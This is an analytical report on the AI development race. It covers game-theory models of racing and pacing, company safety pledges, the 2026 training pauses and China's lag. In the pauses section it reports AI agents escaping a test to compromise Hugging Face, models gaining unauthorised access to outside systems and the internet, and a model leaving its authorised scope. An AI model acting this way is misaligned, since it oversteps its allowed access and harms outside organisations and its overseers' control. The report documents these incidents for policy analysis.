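*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that accelerates while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes AI in general as a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that countries need a shared set of rules.

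*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who doubt that such rules could work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking out of it. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence worked because a country could build weapons without using them and still retaliate if attacked. With AGI, he writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a country that had held back could not respond in time. He thinks mutual restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

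The reply in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is that Ash's figure depends on how bad doom would be. Suppose that winning is worth W, losing to a rival costs W, and doom costs D. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone faces a probability q of doom, so it can expect

(1 − q)W − qD.

If q is greater than W/(W + D), this is negative and the side does better to hold back. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. By this reasoning, they should be willing to hold back if their rivals do, as long as they consider doom at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

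A reader objected that the people in charge may value winning very highly, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. A leader who gave winning and doom equal weight would again arrive at Ash's 50 percent. The reply also leaves Ash's worry about secret development unanswered. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, a side that holds back faces the same chance of doom and is sure to lose if doom does not occur. A side that does not trust its rival therefore still does better to race.

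The two camps therefore disagree only about what to do if a rival stops racing. Which camp a developer is in depends on its leaders' beliefs, so rivals can be in different camps. Suppose two developers both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of doom at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. The more confident developer would race regardless, and the more worried one would stop only if its rival did, so both would race.

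The fact that companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that the view of people who favour racing implies a prisoner's dilemma only if they are right about how the benefits of racing compare with its dangers.

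In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable countries can face a coordination game, but a large lead can also replace that game with a different problem. If one country would win 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the model's formulas give the following results.

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a win is | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.97 times | Races | Races |
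| 0.97 to 3.7 times | Pauses | Races |
| More than 3.7 times | Pauses | Pauses |

In the middle case, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader is confident enough to pause even though the laggard races. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. More trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader had paused.

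Rivals may also have choices that these tables leave out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

### Two firms that can respond at any moment

In most of these games, each side chooses its pace once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms keep adjusting their speeds between 0 and 1. A firm that stops can start again, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*.

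A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

Safety research can handle systems up to a certain capability, and this threshold rises at a constant speed, g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm moving at full speed. There is no risk of disaster until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

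Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on its position:

- If the firms are level and below the threshold, both go at full speed.
- If they are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g.
- If they are level and above it, both pause until safety research catches up, unless they are so far above it that racing pays better than waiting.
- If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go before pausing, then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up.

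The follower can go at full speed without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader may choose to keep racing indefinitely if it would lose too much by waiting.

### Is pacing worth more than racing?

Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year (λ = 0.05) anywhere above the threshold. The discount rate is 10 percent (r = 0.10), α − β is 0.04, and g is 0.5. If both firms start at the threshold and advance with it, their profits grow at 2 percent a year without any danger. Each firm's future is then worth

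1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

years of current profit. If both race, profits grow at 4 percent, but a disaster may end them:

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + 0.05) = 9.09.

This comparison shows that both firms would be better off if they paced together, but not that pacing is an equilibrium. In the first table in this section, both countries would also be better off if both went slowly, yet each would cheat. Whether pacing can last depends on what one firm would gain by breaking away.

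In this model, a firm that breaks away gains almost nothing because its rival sees it speed up and immediately does the same. The firm has no time to build a lead, so it gets the 9.09 from joint racing instead of 12.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no other deviation does better when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The two conditions coincide here because the rival can respond immediately.

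### Three regions

With a constant hazard above the threshold, the outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs. The last column uses the same example, with α = 0.12 and β = 0.08.

| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No | Below 2% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes | 2% to 6% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes | Above 6% a year |

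When the danger is below the lower cutoff, a firm can always do better by racing than by pacing permanently. The worst its rival can do is race too, and even then the firm gets more than it would from pacing.

The leading firm's choice determines the upper cutoff. A leader that stays at the threshold for a while gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

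Suppose the leader has reached the threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader advances with the threshold, its rival catches up after two years. The table gives the value of the leader's future for two pairs of α and β, both with α − β = 0.04.

| What happens | α = 0.12, β = 0.08 | α = 0.08, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races immediately, and so does its rival | 9.1 | 9.1 |
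| The leader slows down, and both pace once they are level | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| The leader slows down, but both race once they are level | 8.9 | 9.3 |

In the middle column, the leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms that expect each other to race will race, even though both would prefer to pace. In the last column, the hazard of 5 percent exceeds the upper cutoff of 4 percent, so the leader gains by slowing down whatever its rival does later.

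In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that slows down alone would gain by speeding up again.

### What moves the boundaries?

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With α at 0.12 and β at 0.08, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Pacing becomes an equilibrium | Racing stops being one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2% a year | 9.6% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.0% a year | 6.0% a year |
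| 0.8 | 0.8% a year | 2.4% a year |

At a hazard of 3 percent, racing is the firms' only equilibrium when g is 0.2. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is 0.5, and racing is not an equilibrium when g is 0.8.

A higher hazard also favours pacing, so firms may cooperate more easily on a very dangerous technology than on a moderately dangerous one. Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. But if the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, patient firms have more reason to pace because they give more weight to dangers late in a race.

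Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. In the main example, two equally advanced firms will pause if they are less than about 2.9 years of full-speed work above the threshold. At that distance, they would have to wait almost six years for safety research to catch up, with a 5 percent hazard throughout. If they are further above the threshold, both gain more from racing than from waiting. An industry that has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle may therefore keep racing, even at a hazard at which it could have paced itself from the start.

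### When firms keep their best models private

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that release each model a fixed time after building it. Rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, and an unreleased model neither earns money nor causes danger. With g at 0.5 and a release lag of four months, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

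The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on how much the firms would lose in a race. These figures come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, again with α = 0.12 and β = 0.08.

| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 12.5 | 12.3 | 4 months |
| 2.5% a year | 12.5 | 11.8 | 19 months |
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 11.1 | 3.4 years |
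| 5% a year | 12.5 | 9.1 | 15 years |

In the first row, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but either would cheat if the lag were longer than four months. In that case, comparing only the joint outcomes would wrongly suggest that the firms could slow down without an enforced agreement. Lags of this length do occur, as with OpenAI's o3.

At a hazard of 5 percent, by contrast, no plausible release lag would make cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not ensure that firms choose it.

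Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This would help only if rivals learned the results quickly and trusted them.

### More than two firms

The hazard depends on the most capable firm, so a single firm that keeps racing can bring the danger back for all the others. Suppose each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping to the slower pace. A firm with one rival can be 90 percent confident that nobody will break away, but a firm with five can be only 59 percent confident. The model leaves out this problem of trust by assuming that each firm's strategy is known. The threat of a renewed race might still deter any one firm from cheating, but Fudenberg and Koh don't test this with more than two firms.

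The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which produces a crowded, loss-making race, shows why the number of firms matters if they are slow to respond to each other. But firms in the model cannot respond to each other at all, so the result does not prove that pacing would fail in a larger version of this game.

### Firms that disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard and exactly where the threshold is. If one firm in the main example believed the hazard was 1 percent, it would value joint racing at 14.3 and pacing at 12.5, so it would race even if the true hazard were 5 percent and its rival knew this.

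Two firms that both want to slow down could still end up racing if they disagree about when a system becomes too dangerous. If one firm thinks safety research has advanced further than its rival thinks, it will keep going past the point where its rival expects it to slow down. The rival may see this as cheating and start to race. Shared tests for when a system has become too dangerous could help firms slow down even without enforcement.

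### Who does the safety research?

In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real developers carry out much of the safety research that raises the threshold. If a firm slowed down and moved staff and compute to this research, the threshold would rise faster and pacing would become easier to sustain. But each firm might leave the research to its rival, since both benefit from it.

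Slowing down could also slow safety research, if researchers need stronger models to study or if they learn about risks by watching systems in use. Firms that wait to learn from a rival's release, as in the model of Choi and colleagues, also need someone to release first. In the main example, firms can sustain pacing even if safety research almost stops, because joint pacing with g close to zero is worth about 10, compared with 9.09 from racing. At a hazard of 3 percent, however, a fall in g from 0.5 to 0.2 makes permanent pacing impossible.

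### Losses beyond profits

In the model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. At a hazard of 1 percent, for example, the firms race because racing is worth 14.3 and pacing 12.5. If each firm's owners would also lose something they valued at about 20 years of current profit, such as their own safety, racing and pacing would be equally attractive.

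It would be hard to create the same incentive with a fine after a disaster, because a firm that had lost all its future profits might be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance could work better if insurers charged more for riskier development, since the firm would pay while it was still in business.

Even firms that pace themselves may accept more danger than the public would want. In the model, a leader above the threshold sometimes does best by racing a little further before it pauses. It decides by weighing its own profits against the risk of losing them, without counting the harm a disaster would do to people who own no part of the firm.

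## Have norms and pledges changed how developers behave?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to hold back in certain circumstances. But each company mostly decides for itself when its promises apply, and each has since withdrawn its strongest promise.

### What the companies promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that AGI development would end in "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

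To keep its charter's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI, OpenAI would have had to judge both the rival's values and its chances of success. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so OpenAI would probably have been close to AGI too and had much to lose by stepping aside. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but abandoned it in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If OpenAI no longer expects a single winner, it has less reason to promise to help one. Dropping the promise also freed OpenAI from an awkward commitment while Anthropic was close behind it.

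Anthropic committed in September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

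Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for Anthropic to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had changed and publicly announced the adjustment.

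There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does, since those safeguards protect fewer people once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. But such clauses also make the safeguards of careful companies depend on the least careful one. If company A may relax its safeguards when C does, and B may relax when A does, one reckless release by C can weaken safeguards at all three.

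Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism).

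GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any promise that a company enforces against itself has this weakness. The critic thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous.

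Making a pause depend on a significant lead also removes the promise when it might matter most. If two developers are level, neither would have to pause, even if both had adopted Anthropic's rule. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers give up the most safety when they are level.

Both companies made new promises on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime, so the wait delays its research only slightly. If a new model would speed up research by 20 percent, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old speed.

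OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. It wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that OpenAI did not specify a numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

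| Promise | When it applies | Does it depend on rivals? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI | Yes | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic may revise it if rivals are less careful | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | The danger is serious and Anthropic has a significant lead | Yes | Anthropic |
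| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | It has trained a model that advances the frontier | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pledge, November 2026 | Building superintelligence would mean losing human control | No | OpenAI |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work or a release several times in 2026.

| Company and period | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
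| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and its largest planned run until August 28 | An attack by its agents on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| Anthropic, August | Its higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests |
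| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November to January | The main training run for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had accidents when they paused in August, so neither pause may have been a response to the other company's restraint. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard reported that Anthropic found three cases that same month in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August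 2026).

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a written rule made a difference. The company had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability before it had evidence that Astra might reach that level, and it slowed scaling when the evidence appeared. But the attack on Hugging Face might have led to the same decision without the rule. To tell whether the rule mattered, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI was planning after the attack but before the Astra results.

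The behaviour of OpenAI's own systems more clearly caused the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

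Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). This suggests that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch while Anthropic and Google were releasing new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report. It is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI had solved the problem by then or had become more willing to accept it.

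Anthropic's latest delay is different because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to meet higher standards of alignment and security. It has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are changing roles, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied by January.

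This goes further than Anthropic's February policy seems to require. In November its best model and OpenAI's were the top two on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic had no obvious lead. The Mythos delay fits the policy better. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. But a company can still use a model in its own research while delaying its release.

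The training pauses were short relative to the pace of progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, progress amounts to 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. Halting all capability work for six weeks could have moved Anthropic down a place in the rankings, but delaying one stage of training should have a smaller effect.

Government pressure does not explain the pauses well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Officials may have pressed the companies in private, especially after the attacks on government websites, but the companies themselves cite security and alignment.

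### Did rivals slow down in response?

None of these explanations gives a rival's restraint as the reason for a pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Rivals had little chance to respond to that pause. OpenAI disclosed it about five days after it began and announced its end on October 23, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that stopped training when it heard the news and resumed when OpenAI announced the end would have paused for about four weeks, compared with OpenAI's 11 days. Pauses this short could encourage restraint only if companies reported both the start and the end immediately.

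Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the last full day. The launches show that both companies kept competing in the market while OpenAI repaired its systems. Both had developed these models earlier, so the launches do not show how fast either was training new ones during the pause.

Norms may also spread through employee statements and accidents. In July, employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which expressed a concern that their employers might have been reluctant to admit. They could not commit the companies to anything, but in September Amodei used the statement's name for his own plan. He asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If Anthropic followed this advice when it delayed its next model, OpenAI's accident influenced it more than OpenAI's restraint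 did.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would be hard for companies to take alone because a joint slowdown might count as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News.

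The other chief executives supported the essay but did not all support the same thing.

- Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
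- Hassabis connected the essay to his own proposal for a standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Musk's version would still let companies use their strongest models to build stronger ones, which is the most dangerous part of a race. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

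Altman's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest example of one company's commitment changing a rival's behaviour. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then encouraged similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so a rival's willingness to match that commitment is weak evidence that it would match a slowdown.

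Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on September 29. It covers internal controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. It cannot have caused OpenAI's September pause, which was nearly over by then. It could have influenced Anthropic's delay, which the company had decided on by October 26, but Amodei does not credit it.

Amodei believes competition for staff also spreads good practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for norms to spread without an agreement between companies, though Amodei gives no examples that an outsider could check. thezvi replies that new recruits may praise a practice to please their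 new employer.

### Are the companies sincere?

Some critics doubt that outsiders can tell whether a pause took place. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. An embedded evaluator could confirm both, but Amodei does not say that anyone will check even the 14-day rule. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it had "recently" delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

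Others suspect that talk of slowing down helps to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was already preparing its share offering when Amodei published his September essay. The company listed on November 19, raised about $81 billion, and published the second essay 11 days later. Its shares rose 16 percent that day, according to UA.News. Investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though the company also joined a major share index that day, which forces some funds to buy.

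The timing is weak evidence of a marketing campaign. By mid-2026 Anthropic was releasing a new Opus model about every eight weeks, so almost any announcement would have fallen within a month of a launch. Anthropic also listed the delay as a risk in its prospectus and warned there that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. A company trying to raise its share price would not obviously choose to say this. Tech Trenches admits it cannot prove that anyone timed the announcements.

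Reed Albergotti of Semafor offers a simpler, financial explanation, according to UA.News. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a company that slows down can show investors a clearer path to profit. If he is right, the pauses are real but cost the companies less than they claim. That would make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, since each company would have less reason to cheat.

Anthropic had already been accused of wanting rules to protect it from newcomers. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei now wants government testing and a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. Tech Trenches replies that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same burden with a fraction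 of the money.

Critics found more support in a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden some state safety rules and allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, in cases of imminent and very serious harm. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the part on state rules. In November, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed.

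The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. The leaked bill shows that some of the lobbying is private, although publicity seems to have changed Anthropic's position. The charge applies to the laws that Anthropic wants, not to delays in its own training runs, which do not burden newcomers and may give them a chance to catch up.

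A pause might also limit a company's legal liability. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If any of them sued, a record of stopping work and fixing the flaws could help OpenAI argue that it had taken reasonable care. Limiting liability is a plausible motive for pausing after an accident, but it explains less about a delay that followed no incident. Amodei argues that obeying new AI laws should not shield companies from liability, and thezvi quotes and supports that argument.

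### What happens to a company that breaks its promise?

In the example from Abraham and colleagues in which danger reduces payoffs by 1, a country gets 6 if both sides go slowly and 7 if it alone goes fast. A penalty of just over 1 would remove the temptation to break a promise to go slowly if others were certain to notice. If they notice half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2. If the promise still binds a country whose rival is already going fast, speeding up gains 2 instead of 1, so the penalty has to be more than 4 with the same chance of detection. A promise that lapses when rivals break theirs is therefore easier to enforce than an unconditional one, but it protects the public less.

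*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, models penalties for breaking safety pledges. Developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and only those that break a pledge are punished, either by their peers or by an institution. In the model, when the race is short, this leads to good outcomes for society at every level of risk the researchers consider. Punishing all risk-taking does worse because it also stops developers from taking risks that would benefit society.

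Penalties for breaking norms and pledges were mostly weak in 2026. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nine months later it still completed the largest share offering in history. Some of its researchers resigned in protest at how the industry was behaving, and losing staff hurts a company that recruits partly on its reputation for safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, although its reputation depended on safe aircraft.

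Securities law may now provide a stronger penalty, since Anthropic is accountable to investors for what it tells them. But the law prohibits misleading investors, so a company could abandon a voluntary delay without penalty as long as it described its plans honestly.

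## If the leaders slow down, do the others catch up?

If a leader slows down, a fast follower will probably slow down too, because it gets part of its speed from the leader. Critics of pacing often object that the leader would lose its lead, but this assumes that rivals would keep going at their present speed. How long a leader can pace without losing its lead depends on how much the follower slows. Most attempts to estimate this concern the United States and China.

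### How followers save effort

A leader pays to find out which ideas work, and a follower can avoid much of that cost by reading published methods, hiring people who know unpublished ones, or stealing them. A follower can also learn from the leader what is worth attempting. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

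Waiting also makes some purchases cheaper. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, notes that leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and at far lower prices. ChinaTalk calls all these savings "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind.

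These savings narrow a gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, and Epoch AI is sceptical that most of them do. Leaders can also copy followers' ideas, especially from open models, and researchers move in both directions. Distillation favours followers most clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation also lets a follower avoid some of the leader's largest costs. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the answers the leader's model learned to give through this process. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6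 to 45.8 percent.

Chinese developers have collected far more than that from American models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages to five companies over five months.

The number of messages does not show how much the companies learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns that Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distillation helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI points out that followers probably still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well on many kinds of task. If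 Beren is right, a slowdown in America would hold Chinese developers back much less than the estimates below suggest.

### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Followers also benefit as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues use the term "compute investment efficiency" for the relationship between spending on training compute and the resulting model's performance. It improves when chips do more calculations per dollar or when better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

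Leaders gain from the same improvements, so they normally keep their advantage. The exception is what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where extra compute stops making a model more useful. Software for recognising handwritten digits reached over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while others caught up.

A leader that chooses to stop at a fixed capability creates a similar ceiling. A follower with an eighth of the leader's training budget can match the leader's last model once training such a model costs an eighth as much. If chips double their performance per dollar every two years and nothing else improves, this takes six years. If better algorithms also halve the cost every year, it takes two.

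Most of the follower's progress in this example comes from better algorithms, and Epoch AI thinks developers with the most compute have produced many of the most notable advances. If the leaders stopped their research on algorithms as well as their large training runs, the follower would have to find more of the improvements itself.

### How far behind is China?

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, that put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Chinese developers may have trained their models, perhaps unwittingly, to do well on the public tests.

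In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on the Americans' work. The first figure came mainly from Epoch AI. The second relied on the Institute for Progress, which estimated that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. From limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments, the institute estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

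80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This fits the other figures. If 16 times the compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, then four times the chips (two doublings) is worth half that, or 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, uses a ratio of about 9 to 1 between the US and China, and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart. The table applies 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio, then subtracts an actual gap of 6.5 months.

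| American compute advantage | Lead that compute alone predicts | Part that following would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 5.9 months | None |

With the lowest ratio, compute accounts for almost the whole gap and China appears to gain nothing by following. That seems unlikely given how much effort Chinese companies put into distillation, but it shows how uncertain the figure of 13 to 14 months is. No one knows China's compute precisely either. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with confidence only to within a factor of ten.

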